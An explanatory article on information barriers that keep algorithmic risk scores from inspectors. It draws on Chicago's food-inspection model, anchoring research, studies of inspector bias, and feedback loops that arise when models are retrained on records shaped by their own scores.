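# Keeping algorithmic risk scores from inspectors: information barriers and anchoring

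## Risk scores in inspection and where a barrier stands

In 2015 the Chicago Department of Public Health began using a statistical model to estimate which restaurants were likely to have a critical food-safety violation, so that inspectors could visit those restaurants sooner. The department's Director of Food Protection saw the estimates and drew up the schedule. The inspectors did not see the estimates, according to Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic's *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019).

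An estimate of this kind is a risk score: a model's estimate of how likely a site or case is to have the problem the regulator is looking for. An information barrier is a rule or system design that keeps the score from the person gathering evidence, either permanently or until that person has recorded findings. (In finance the same term means a wall between departments of one firm, and in arms control a device that lets inspectors confirm what a sealed container holds without revealing the design of the warhead inside.)

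The worry behind such barriers is that an inspector who knows the scores may find trouble more readily at a high-scoring site and look less hard at a low-scoring one. But a score also carries real information, and an inspector without it might miss something. The Chicago case does not settle whether withholding the score makes findings more accurate, or what is lost by doing so. Kannan and colleagues mention the arrangement only in passing and give no reason for it, so it may have been a deliberate safeguard or simply the way schedules reached the staff.

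### How a model arrives at a score

Chicago's model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each of 16 facts about an inspection by a weight, adds the results to get z, and turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A critical violation at the last inspection has a weight of 0.427, which multiplies the odds of another one by about 1.5. The weight for an alcohol licence is nearly as large. Other inputs include the time since the last visit, the day's high temperature, and the density of burglaries and sanitation complaints nearby.

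The weights came from 17,075 routine inspections between September 2011 and April 2014. Each inspection supplied a label, a recorded outcome that developers use to train or test a model. In Chicago the label was "yes" if the inspector had cited at least one of 14 critical violations, which happened in about 14 per cent of the inspections.

A label shows what an inspector wrote down, which may differ from what was in the kitchen. The city sorted its inspectors into six groups, whose hit rates (the share of inspected cases in which inspectors record the problem as found) ranged from 2.4 to 40.6 per cent. Kannan and colleagues could not tell whether some inspectors were stricter or some inspected worse restaurants. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) looked at restaurants that inspectors from more than one group had visited, and concluded that the difference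 was due to the inspectors.

The scores incorporate that difference in strictness. A link to the strictest group of inspectors multiplies a restaurant's odds by 4.7, far more than anything in the restaurant's own record does. Sources differ on whose group counts. Kannan and colleagues say it is the group of the inspector who made the last visit, while the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* page lists "inspector assigned" among the predictors. In either case, an inspector who relied on the score would be relying partly on some inspector's strictness, possibly her own.

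Other regulators build scores from similar material. The UK's Food Standards Agency developed a tool to predict the hygiene rating, from 0 to 5, of food businesses awaiting their first inspection. Because these businesses had no inspection record, the model used about 120 data descriptors, such as business type, size, opening hours and the census profile of the area, according to the agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* transparency record.

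A track record, where one exists, tends to be useful. The OECD's *Data-Driven, Information-Enabled Regulatory Delivery* (2021) describes how analysts in Lombardy tested the factors that safety inspectors had been using to choose construction sites. The best predictor was the trend in a company's past compliance, while the monetary value of the site was almost useless. Safety supervisors with only one or very few sites had worse compliance than those with many, although inspectors had assumed that supervisors with many sites would be overstretched.

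Most such scores cover only one part of what regulators mean by risk, the likelihood of harm. The OECD defines risk as that likelihood combined with the scale and severity of the harm, and finds severity hard to predict. A score of 0.8 in Chicago would mean that a critical violation is likely, but would not indicate how many people it might make ill.

### Why regulators rank sites at all

Chicago had about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 food establishments, or over 400 each. Many regulators have similar ratios, and some of these ratios are getting worse. Between 2012/13 and October 2023, the number of food hygiene staff in post fell by 9.1 per cent and the number of food standards officers by 32.5 per cent, while the number of businesses rose by 5.7 per cent over the decade, according to Food Standards Agency figures reported in Food Safety News' *FSA voices concern about lack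 of local authority resources for food safety* (2025).

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to the internal watchdog report cited in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (2026) reports that the union federation AFL-CIO counts 618 federal inspectors and estimates they would need 191 years to visit every workplace under their jurisdiction once. The two counts may rest on different definitions of an inspector, but with either number, most workplaces will go unvisited for a very long time.

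A regulator can choose sites to inspect by the calendar, complaints, officers' memories or a model. Labour inspectorates have adopted models too. EU-OSHA's *The future role of big data and machine learning* describes a Norwegian tool that appears to identify high-risk companies fairly precisely. The OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* recommends AI for targeting inspections but warns that skewed data can lead a regulator to target some groups improperly.

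The size of the benefit from a risk score is less certain than the case for using one. Chicago's evidence comes from a simulation in which the city reordered 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014 by score. Inspectors had found a critical violation in 258 of them. In the reordered schedule, 69 per cent of the 258 fell in the first half, compared with 55 per cent in the real one, and inspectors would have reached them 7.4 days earlier on average. The standard deviation was 25 days, and inspectors would have found some violations later than they did. The simulation also assumes that a violation found on one date would have been there on any other date in the two months. Kannan and colleagues doubt this for temperature violations, which are more common in summer.

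In that test, the city calculated the scores only after the inspectors had finished, so no score could have influenced what they found. Once the model was in daily use, only the barrier could give the same assurance.

### Who can see the score at each stage

The score is meant for selecting inspections. The staff who run the model and whoever plans the visits both see it. In Chicago, every restaurant eventually gets its routine inspection and the score affects only the order, but elsewhere a score can determine whether anyone visits at all. A flagged case is a site or case that the regulator selects because of a high score. A control case is one that the regulator selects at random and sends for the same check.

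When a manager assigns sites to inspectors and dates, each inspector needs to know the address and date but not the risk score. But a manager who knows the scores may give the worst-looking sites to the most experienced inspector, or set aside a whole morning for them, and inspectors can infer the scores from such choices. Any route by which an inspector can infer a withheld score is leakage. Chicago's schedule was one such route. Kannan and colleagues point out that an inspector who finds a restaurant early in the schedule may realise that it has priority and judge it more strictly.

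The Food Standards Agency expected environmental health officers to use its predictions to plan their inspections, but it also lists inspectors seeing the predicted ratings as a risk. Where the same officer plans the visits and makes them, a barrier can't keep the score from the inspector without also keeping it from the planner.

When an inspector reads the file to prepare for a visit, the risk score may appear on the same screen as the address and past reports. Hiding the score there is mostly a matter of software permissions. Its inputs are harder to hide, and the regulator may not want to hide them. For example, Chicago's model uses last year's critical violation, which an inspector would also reasonably want to check. The usual barrier therefore hides the score but leaves much of the information behind it visible.

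The inspector then gathers evidence, deciding which fridges to probe, whom to question and when to leave. Knowing the score could do the most lasting damage at this stage, because a later reviewer who reconsiders the inspector's judgement will still lack any evidence the inspector didn't collect.

At the judgement stage, the inspector decides whether what she saw is a violation and, if so, of which grade. Until July 2018, Chicago's code had 14 critical, 15 serious and 16 minor violations, and some of the critical ones depended on whether hand-washing or toilet facilities were "adequate". The inspector's expectations could influence how she applies a word like that. Her decision then goes into the database, where it can become a training label.

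The last stage is review, when a supervisor signs off the report or the business appeals. A supervisor who can see the scores might question a clean report on a high-scoring site but approve the same report on a low-scoring one. The score would then affect the final record even though the inspector never knew it.

### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Anchoring occurs when a value seen beforehand shifts a later judgement more than the information in it justifies. A good risk score should shift an inspector's judgement somewhat. Suppose one kitchen in five has a critical violation, but among kitchens with a high score it is one in two. An inspector notices a lukewarm fridge, which is three times as likely in a kitchen with a violation as in one without. If she does not know the score, her odds of a violation should rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43 per cent. If she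 knows the score is high, they should rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 per cent. If she knows the score and instead estimates 90 per cent, the extra 15 points are anchoring.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already expects. An inspector who expects a dirty kitchen may open every cupboard until they find mouse droppings, then spend only fifteen minutes at a café with a low risk score.

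Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine did not flag. An officer whose screen lists a takeaway as "compliant" might skip the cold store and record a pass.

If flagged kitchens have a high hit rate after inspectors learn the scores, inspection records will seldom show whether any of the three biases raised it or the model is right about those kitchens.

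The Food Standards Agency's transparency record for its prediction tool lists "Inspection Bias", the risk that a predicted rating influences an officer's view of a business before the full inspection. It separately lists "Decision Automation Bias / Technological Halo Effect", under which it also includes undue distrust of the system. The agency's remedies were impact assessments, sessions with experts and written guidance on use, none of which hid the prediction from officers. The agency's *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses* explains that it decided not to put the tool into live use, so it is unknown whether these remedies would have been enough.

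### The main designs

| Design | What it hides | From whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score fully visible | Nothing | Nobody | Does not apply |
| Score kept with schedulers | The score | Inspectors | The end of the inspection, or permanently |
| Score withheld and control cases mixed in | The score, and whether the case is flagged or control | Whoever checks the case | The outcome is on record, or permanently |
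| Score disclosed after findings are recorded (delayed disclosure) | The score | Inspectors | They have recorded an independent judgement |

The Food Standards Agency's tool left the score fully visible. Chicago kept its score with the scheduler, and so does Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate. Ofsted's *Risk assessment methodology for further education and skills providers* (2019) states that inspectors "do not have access to the risk assessments". Keeping the score with the scheduler is probably the easiest barrier to set up where planning and inspecting are already separate jobs. But it does little to prevent leakage. If high scores are the only reason for a visit, inspectors can infer a high score from the visit itself.

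One way to address that problem is to mix in control cases, as in the UK's checks on benefit advances. A caseworker may receive a case because of its score or by chance, and nothing on the file shows which. How well this works depends on the share of control cases. If nine referrals in ten are flagged cases, a caseworker who assumes that every file was flagged will be right nine times out of ten. Adding control cases makes the flagged ones harder to identify, but each one uses a check that could have gone to a case with a higher score.

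Delayed disclosure gives up less of the score's information. The inspector commits to a judgement, sees the score, and can then look again if the two disagree. This protects the findings only if the system keeps the original judgement alongside any revision, because the original is the only one made without knowledge of the score. If the inspector learns the score back at the office, looking again also requires another visit to the kitchen.

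## How a known score can change what an inspector finds

An information barrier is worth having only if knowing the score changes what inspectors record by more than the score's information justifies. Psychologists have studied anchoring for decades, mostly in laboratories, and economists have found that what restaurant inspectors record depends on more than the state of the kitchen. This research makes it plausible that knowing a score would distort an inspection, but none of these studies tested an algorithmic score.

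### Two explanations of anchoring

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Each person said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who got 10 from the wheel and 45 among those who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

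Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from a number, move towards a more plausible answer, and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting number themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product, which one group saw as 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and the other as 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median guesses were 2,250 and 512, presumably because the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. An inspector's first impression at the door might act as an anchor in the same way, with or without a risk score.

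Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that anchoring works through what people recall. Someone asked whether the percentage of UN members that are African is above or below 65 considers whether it might be 65 and thinks of facts that fit, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts then come to mind more easily when she makes her own estimate. In their experiments, the strength of the effect depended on whether the recalled facts applied to the later question, and the effect could reverse when that question was different enough. This is hard to explain if people start from a number and adjust too little. Four further studies in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999) also supported selective recall.

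Psychologists still disagree about how much of anchoring each explanation accounts for. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* cites research suggesting that adjustment matters more when people generate the starting number themselves, and selective recall when someone else supplies it. Someone else supplies a risk score, so selective recall probably explains its effects better. But people in these experiments searched only their memories. An inspector also searches a building, and the experiments did not test whether a number would steer that search in the same way. If it does, the score can affect what the inspector photographs, and a colleague who has not seen the score can't correct for that by judging the same photographs afresh, as she could if the inspector had only adjusted too little.

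Professional experience does not seem to prevent anchoring. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand for either 34 or 12 months in prison for an identical crime. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, although they knew the "prosecutor" was a computer science student. The difference in sentences was roughly a third of the difference between the demands, about the same proportion as with the wheel of fortune. Inspectors have much better reasons to heed a risk score than the judges had to heed the student, so it is harder to say how much of the score's influence is undue.

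### What sways inspectors besides the site

An inspector may record more violations at one establishment if the previous one on her round was worse. Ibanez and Toffel (2017) tested this in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, using 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. They compared each inspector's visits to the same establishment on different dates, so that a strict inspector or a kitchen that was always dirty could not produce the result.

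*Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* gives the final estimates. Each extra violation at an inspector's previous establishment is associated with 1.7 per cent more violations at the next. Inspectors record about 2.4 violations in an average inspection, so ten extra violations at the previous establishment would add less than half a violation at the next. When the previous establishment had worsened by at least two violations since its own last inspection, the inspector recorded about 8 per cent more violations at the next. An improvement of at least two violations had no detectable effect.

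Ibanez and Toffel suggest two mechanisms. Staff at a kitchen with many violations may be resentful, and the inspector may carry the bad mood to her next visit. Or the bad kitchen may lead her to expect poor compliance in general and look for evidence of it, which would be confirmation bias. Only the second resembles what a risk score might do. The effect was about as strong after an overnight break as within a single day, and weaker traces of it appeared two and three inspections later. That seems a long time for a bad mood to last, so changed expectations are perhaps the more likely mechanism.

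The pattern could also arise if an inspector's strictness changes over time, for example after her supervisor criticises her for missing violations. She would then record more violations at several establishments in a row, even if no visit influenced the next. Ibanez and Toffel control for the month, the year and the inspector's growing experience, but not for a fortnight in which one inspector was unusually strict, or a hot week that affected every fridge in the district. Lasting differences between neighbourhoods are less of a concern, because they compare each establishment only with itself.

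In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied how a change of inspector affects the number of violations reported, using 426,831 regular, unannounced inspections of Florida restaurants from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 per cent more violations than a repeat inspector did on her second visit, and the gap was largest for critical violations. Each further visit by a repeat inspector lowered the count by less than 2 per cent.

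Jin and Lee estimated every inspector's usual strictness and allowed for it, in case the new inspector was simply a stricter person. They also allowed for lasting differences between restaurants. Florida might have sent new inspectors to restaurants that it suspected, so Jin and Lee also looked only at the changes of inspector that local retirements and hiring could explain. Inspectors mostly covered territories near their homes, and this turnover strongly predicted when a restaurant would get a new one. In this analysis, the new inspectors still reported more violations.

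Another possibility is that restaurants learn what their usual inspector cares about and neglect the rest, which a new inspector then finds. Jin and Lee found only a small effect of this kind for critical violations, none for a middle category called risk factors, and the opposite for non-critical violations. They think it more likely that inspectors become less thorough on repeat visits, because the number of extra violations a new inspector found grew with the number of visits the previous inspector had made. Ibanez and Toffel similarly found that inspectors cited about 11 per cent fewer violations when they returned to an establishment.

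Jin and Lee call the remaining difference a "fresh-eye effect", but it covers anything special about an inspector's first visit, including less willingness to overlook a violation she notices. Perhaps a repeat inspector expects a familiar kitchen to be in order and checks less of it. Her memory would then affect the inspection rather like a low risk score. The inspection records cannot confirm this because they don't include inspectors' expectations.

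So inspectors' findings vary with things other than the site, and by enough to matter. We can only guess how far this applies to risk scores. A score might influence an inspector more than an unrelated kitchen she inspected that morning, because it concerns the site she is visiting and has the regulator's backing, but she might also ignore it.

### Four routes from a score to a finding

Inspectors have a lot of freedom over how long they stay and where they look. The inspections in Ibanez and Toffel's sample lasted 63 minutes on average, but ranged from 5 minutes to four and a half hours. An inspector who searches longer because of a high score will tend to find more violations, even if the restaurant is no worse than its neighbours.

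A low score can also mislead an inspector by causing her to cut the search short. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 low-scoring sites have a serious violation, and full inspections would find 90 of them while hurried ones would find 50. If the low scores cause inspectors to hurry, 40 more sites with a serious violation get a clean report. The regulator's records will then make the model look better than it is, since few violations turn up where it predicted few. By contrast, an inspector who searches a high-scoring site unnecessarily loses an afternoon but finds out that the search was unnecessary.

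Ibanez and Toffel found a mild version of this in inspections that were at risk of running past the inspector's usual finishing time. Inspectors completed these inspections about 4 per cent faster and cited 5 per cent fewer violations. The drop was in non-critical violations, with no detectable change in critical ones. Inspectors in a hurry may still do the most important checks carefully, in which case low scores would lead them to miss fewer serious violations than in the invented example.

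An inspector's expectations have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous. A fridge at 9°C may be faulty, or the staff may have just loaded a warm delivery. If selective recall works during inspections as it does in the laboratory, an inspector who has seen a high score will more readily recall other faulty fridges, while one who has seen a low score will more readily recall deliveries. Both can report honestly on the same fridge and disagree about whether it is a violation.

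Something like this may lie behind the carry-over between establishments. Each extra violation at the previous establishment raised the number of citations per hour by 1.0 per cent but the length of the visit by only about 0.4 per cent. The inspectors may have looked harder in the time they had or judged doubtful cases more severely. Ibanez and Toffel assume the inspectors looked harder, and treat every extra citation as a real violation that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, because an inspector needs evidence to cite one. Jin and Lee also rule out invented violations, because Florida restaurants can appeal.

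The assumption that extra suspicion uncovers only real violations is reasonable for mouse droppings, but less so for whether a worktop is clean enough. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the study, estimates that inspectors would detect 11 per cent more violations if the carry-over effects were twice as strong and the effects of long days disappeared. If the assumption holds, showing inspectors a high score would help them find real violations, and a barrier would make them miss some. If suspicion also leads inspectors to record violations on doubtful evidence, some of the increase would be false.

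Small shifts in judgement matter most near a grade boundary. In Los Angeles County, inspectors deduct points from 100, but the county publishes only a letter grade, and 90 points earn an A. Makofske (2025) reports in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* that a suspicious number of restaurants score exactly 90. For some violations, inspectors deduct either 2 or 4 points, depending on how severe they think the violation is. In 2017 the county added a 3-point penalty for restaurants with more than one 4-point violation. A restaurant with two such violations and no others previously scored 92, but under the new rule it would score 89 and lose its A. If the inspector marked one of them as a 2-point violation, the restaurant would score 94.

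Makofske estimates that where the new rule put a letter grade at stake, inspectors became 46 per cent more likely to choose the smaller deduction. They were apparently sparing restaurants a worse grade, and no risk score was involved. But the same discretion would let an inspector who knows that a restaurant has a high risk score choose 4 points where she would otherwise have chosen 2. Inspectors who use their discretion in these ways would be hard to identify by their general leniency, since those in Los Angeles who responded most to the letter grade appeared to be stricter than their colleagues overall.

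An inspector may also go along with a score she doesn't believe because agreeing with the model is safer for her. Suppose she passes a high-scoring restaurant and a month later forty customers fall ill. The file will show that the regulator's model had flagged the place, and she will have to explain why she disagreed. If she had recorded a doubtful violation instead, the owner might have complained, but she could have pointed to the score. If she misses a violation at a low-scoring restaurant, she can use the score as an excuse.

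This fear of blame is an inference from inspectors' incentives. Neither Ibanez and Toffel nor Jin and Lee measured it. Inspectors also face pressure in the other direction, because citing violations can lead to confrontations with staff and threats of appeals or lawsuits. But if the fear is real, training inspectors to recognise their biases won't remove it, because an inspector who reads the evidence correctly can still write down the safer answer. Withholding the score keeps her from knowing which answer is safer.

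### How much a score should count

Some of a score's influence is legitimate, as the example of the lukewarm fridge showed. Suppose again that 20 per cent of all sites have a serious violation, and that an inspector finds evidence that is three times as likely at a site with a serious violation as at a site without one. This time, suppose also that 40 per cent of flagged sites have a serious violation.

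The evidence alone still takes her odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43 per cent. If she knows that the site is flagged, they start at 2:3 and rise to 2:1, or 67 per cent, and the extra 24 points are justified. (The calculation assumes that the score and the site evidence are separate clues, so that among sites with a violation, flagged ones are no more likely than others to show this evidence, and likewise among sites without one.)

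Now suppose she also reads the file before the visit, as Ibanez and Toffel say inspectors typically do, and sees the past violations that gave the site its high score. Those violations have already raised the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 8/3. If she treats them as new evidence and multiplies by 8/3 again, she arrives at 16:3, or 84 per cent.

| What the inspector counts | Odds of a serious violation | Probability |
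|---|---|---|
| Site evidence alone | 1:4 × 3 = 3:4 | 43% |
| Site evidence and the score | 2:3 × 3 = 2:1 | 67% |
| Site evidence, the score, and the same past record again | 2:1 × 8/3 = 16:3 | 84% |

Among flagged sites with this evidence, one in three has no serious violation, but the inspector believes that only about one in six has none. Anchoring has added 17 percentage points to her estimate of the probability of a serious violation. If the regulator closes kitchens when that probability passes 75 per cent, she will close this one by mistake. She might never notice the error, because the file and the score look to her like two sources that agree. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people feel more confident when their sources agree, but that sources agree most often when they overlap, which makes predictions from them less accurate.

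Hiding the score from an inspector doesn't prevent this double counting if she can still read the file. She can correctly combine the past record with the site evidence and report 67 per cent. Her office, which knows the score, may then multiply her odds by 8/3 and get 84 per cent, counting the past record twice even though the barrier kept the score from her.

A regulator that wants an independent finding should therefore ask the inspector how strong the site evidence is, and leave the combined estimate to someone else. In this example she would report a factor of 3, and the office could multiply the flagged site's odds of 2:3 by 3 to get the correct 67 per cent. If she reports only "67 per cent", nobody can tell whether she has already counted the score. If she has, her finding will also distort the data that the regulator later uses to train the model.

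Few inspectors could express the strength of evidence such as a greasy extractor hood as a number, but they can call it weak or strong, record temperatures and take photographs without estimating the site's overall risk. They should also record what they checked and for how long, especially if they found nothing, because a clean full inspection and a clean hurried one would both go into the database as "no violations found". A clean result multiplies the odds of a serious violation by 0.1 if a full inspection finds 90 per cent of such violations, and by 0.5 if a hurried one finds only half. At a low-scoring site with starting odds of 1:9, the chance of a serious violation is about 1 per cent after a clean full inspection and about 5 per cent after a clean hurried one.

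## How visible scores distort the data used to train and test the model

A regulator acts on its inspectors' findings, for example by ordering repairs or closing a kitchen, and its analysts later use the same findings as labels to test the model and train the next version. If knowing the score changes what inspectors record, it also changes those labels. A regulator might therefore want an information barrier even if it is happy for inspectors to look harder at high-scoring sites.

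A feedback loop begins when an inspector sees a site's high score and records more violations there than she otherwise would have. Analysts then compare the scores with the records, see more violations at high-scoring sites, and conclude that the model works. They add the records to the training data, and the next model gives similar sites high scores again.

### How a useless model can appear to work

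Suppose a model flags every restaurant whose street number ends in 7, which has nothing to do with hygiene. Serious violations exist at 20 per cent of both flagged and unflagged restaurants. When inspectors are told a restaurant is "high risk", they detect 80 per cent of real violations and wrongly cite 10 per cent of clean restaurants. At unflagged restaurants, they detect 60 per cent and wrongly cite 5 per cent.

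| Per 1,000 restaurants inspected | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants with a real violation | 200 | 200 |
| Real violations recorded | 160 | 120 |
| Clean restaurants wrongly cited | 80 | 40 |
| Recorded hit rate | 24% | 16% |

The model appears 1.5 times better than chance. Half of the 80 extra records are real violations that inspectors would otherwise have missed, and half are wrong citations. If appeals removed every wrong citation, the flagged restaurants would still have 160 citations, compared with 120 for the others. The comparison is therefore misleading even if Ibanez and Toffel are right that all extra citations are real violations, because inspectors searched the other restaurants less thoroughly.

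These inspectors could even make a harmful model look useful. If only 12 per cent of flagged restaurants had a violation, against 20 per cent of the rest, the inspectors would record violations at 18.4 per cent of flagged restaurants and 16 per cent of the rest. The regulator would believe the model was working while sending its inspectors first to the restaurants less likely to have a violation.

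If inspectors don't know which restaurants the model flagged, they record violations at 16 per cent of restaurants in both groups, and the useless model's apparent advantage disappears. Inspectors still miss 80 of every 200 violations, but their records are equally poor for both groups. These errors make a good model look slightly worse than it is. If 30 per cent of flagged restaurants had a violation, the true ratio of the flagged group's violation rate to the unflagged group's would be 1.5. The recorded ratio would be 1.34 if inspectors didn't see the score and 1.94 if they did.

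Medical researchers measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test by comparing its result with a more trustworthy one, the reference standard. If the person judging the reference standard already knows the test result, the two are more likely to agree. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a review of research on how police recognise drug use, calls this "diagnostic review bias". *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a reporting guideline for dental research, warns that it leads researchers to overestimate a test's accuracy when the reference standard requires subjective interpretation. In an inspection, the risk score is the test and the inspector's finding is the reference standard. For the same reason, the evaluation of a child-protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania,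 relied on investigators who had not seen the score.

### What happens when the regulator retrains the model

Suppose the analysts train a logistic regression on the street-number records. It would give a street number ending in 7 a weight of about 0.51, more than the 0.427 that Chicago's model gives to a critical violation at the last inspection. The new model would flag the same restaurants, inspectors would react the same way, and the hit rates would again be 24 and 16 per cent. The error would persist through every round of retraining, but it would grow only if inspectors heard how well the model was doing and began to trust it more.

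*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision based on a model's prediction changes the outcome used to train the model. For example, a lender might charge supposedly risky borrowers a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default, and then train its model on those defaults. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation of such a loop in a recommender system, where each decision shifted the probability of the outcome by 20 per cent in the direction of that decision. The model started out unbiased, but with retraining its errors grew to about 0.2 upwards for one group of users and 0.2 downwards for another, then levelled off.

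Errors can also grow each time a model is retrained. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records of about 31,000 patients to simulate a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. In the simulation, a wrong prediction of death could lead doctors to switch a patient to palliative care. The patient then died, and the death went into the next training set. The model at first wrongly predicted death for 20 per cent of survivors, and when doctors always followed its predictions, that share rose with each update. In one comparison, a model that was never updated eventually outperformed one that was updated every year.

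The simulated doctors' wrong predictions changed what happened to patients, whereas an inspector's wrong citation changes only the record. This makes little difference to the simulation, which just replaces one label with another. A bigger difference is that when doctors fully trusted the model, every wrong prediction became a label, while in the street-number example the flag adds wrong citations at only 5 per cent of clean restaurants. Adam and colleagues describe their scenario as a worst case, and found that the error rate rose more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

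Their follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels at the first update. One raised the threshold for a positive prediction, so the model made fewer errors that could become labels. The other kept the original threshold but let only half of the errors become labels, and it protected the model better over the following years. A barrier works in this second way, by making a wrong score less likely to lead to a wrong record. This suggests that a regulator can't fully replace a barrier by flagging fewer sites, although nobody has repeated the simulation with inspection data.

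The usual performance measures can miss the damage. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases stayed almost constant for one type of model, even as that model made many more wrong predictions. The model kept patients in nearly the same order but scored more and more of them above the threshold for predicting death. This matters less in Chicago, which uses scores to order its visits, than it would for an agency that opens an investigation whenever a score passes a threshold.

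Testing the model before launch doesn't rule out the loop either. Hospitals often run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions on new patients but clinicians don't see the predictions. Adam and colleagues point out that such a trial cannot show how predictions will affect later labels, because nobody is acting on the predictions yet. Chicago's simulation has the same limitation.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but Adam and colleagues also cite an analysis of real house prices. It found that price estimates on the property website Zillow amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices when the estimates were too high. These estimates closely resemble visible risk scores because they can influence sale prices, which then become data for later estimates. However, inspectors have no stake in finding violations comparable to a house seller's interest in a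 high price.

Adam and colleagues suggest that a regulator look for the loop in its own records by checking whether, after launch, the model has flagged a larger share of the cases that turn out positive. In the street-number example, if the model flags one restaurant in ten, those restaurants account for 10 per cent of recorded violations before inspectors see the scores and 14 per cent afterwards. A general increase in strictness would raise the hit rates of both flagged and unflagged restaurants but leave this share about the same. The share would also rise if the flagged restaurants got worse, so a rise suggests a loop but doesn't prove there is one.

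### Missing outcomes and uneven targeting

An information barrier can't supply findings for sites that nobody inspects. If a regulator visits only flagged sites and records violations at 24 per cent of them, it has no rate for unflagged sites to compare with that figure. It also never learns about a filthy kitchen with a low risk score, so retraining can't correct that score.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves how misleading inspected cases can be. In the proof, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each case's true outcome equals its score, so the true average is 0.5. Auditors check every case with a score above 0.5 and a small share of the rest. If that share is one in ten, the average among checked cases is 0.70, and it approaches 0.75 as the share falls towards zero. If the outcomes run opposite to the scores, the same audit gives an average of about 0.30.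 Every auditor records the outcome perfectly, so hiding the scores from them would not correct these averages.

The number of past inspections can also vary between establishments. Chicago visits most food establishments twice a year but some lower-risk ones only once every two years. Suppose inspectors have a 16 per cent chance of recording a violation on any visit. Over two years, about 50 per cent of the establishments with four visits will have at least one violation on record, compared with 16 per cent of those with one visit. A model that counted any violation in the past two years would treat the frequently visited establishments as worse. Chicago's model avoids this particular problem because it uses only the result of the last inspection.

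When an agency allocates visits by past findings, the imbalance can reinforce itself. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and Friedler (2017) modelled police patrols that go where officers have previously discovered crime. Officers discover crime where they patrol, so the system keeps sending them to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates. This can happen even if the officers don't know any score and judge what they see correctly. Crimes reported by the public weaken the effect but do not remove it.

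*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model's training or test data depend on decisions based on its earlier predictions. An inspection can also change the site. If the model prompts an early visit and the owner repairs a fridge as a result, a model trained on next year's clean record may rate similar restaurants as safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) warns that a new score can be inaccurate in this way when it replaces one that already drives interventions. An information barrier doesn't prevent this, because the visit leads to the repair whether or not the inspector knows the score.

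### What Chicago's records reveal about who inspected and why

Chicago's two-month test included 99 restaurants where the strictest group of inspectors had done the previous inspection. The model put all 99 among the first 234 of the 1,637 visits. Inspectors cited 43 of them (43 per cent) for a critical violation, compared with 14 per cent of the other restaurants.

Kannan and colleagues object that this treats clean and dirty restaurants alike because of an inspector none of them chose. The model correctly predicted what inspectors would record. But if the same strict inspectors returned to the same restaurants, it may have predicted their strictness rather than the state of the kitchens. An information barrier would not have helped, because these inspections took place before any scores existed.

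The evidence is mixed on whether more objective violations depend less on the inspector. Kannan and colleagues cite research from the Seattle area which found that inspectors were consistent on temperature violations but not in their overall scores. In Chicago, the strictest group of inspectors had the highest hit rate for food temperature too, perhaps because its members took more readings or inspected worse restaurants.

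Kannan and colleagues recommend that the city stop using the inspector's group as a predictor. This would remove the most obvious unfairness, but past violations would still count against a restaurant, and strict inspectors are more likely to record violations. The labels would still come from inspectors who differ in strictness. Another option is to include the inspector when fitting the weights, then score every restaurant as if the same inspector were going to visit.

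The reason for a visit affects the records too. The city left complaint inspections out of the training data because complaints can reflect the complainants' prejudices. Research elsewhere had found that residents were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food.

FINDER was a system that used Google users' searches and locations to detect signs of food poisoning. Between November 2016 and March 2017, inspectors found critical violations at 52.3 per cent of the restaurants it flagged, compared with 22.7 per cent in routine inspections. But FINDER led to only 132 inspections, while the routine programme had to cover every restaurant and made 9,495. The hit rates are therefore weak evidence of which system is better at ranking restaurants.

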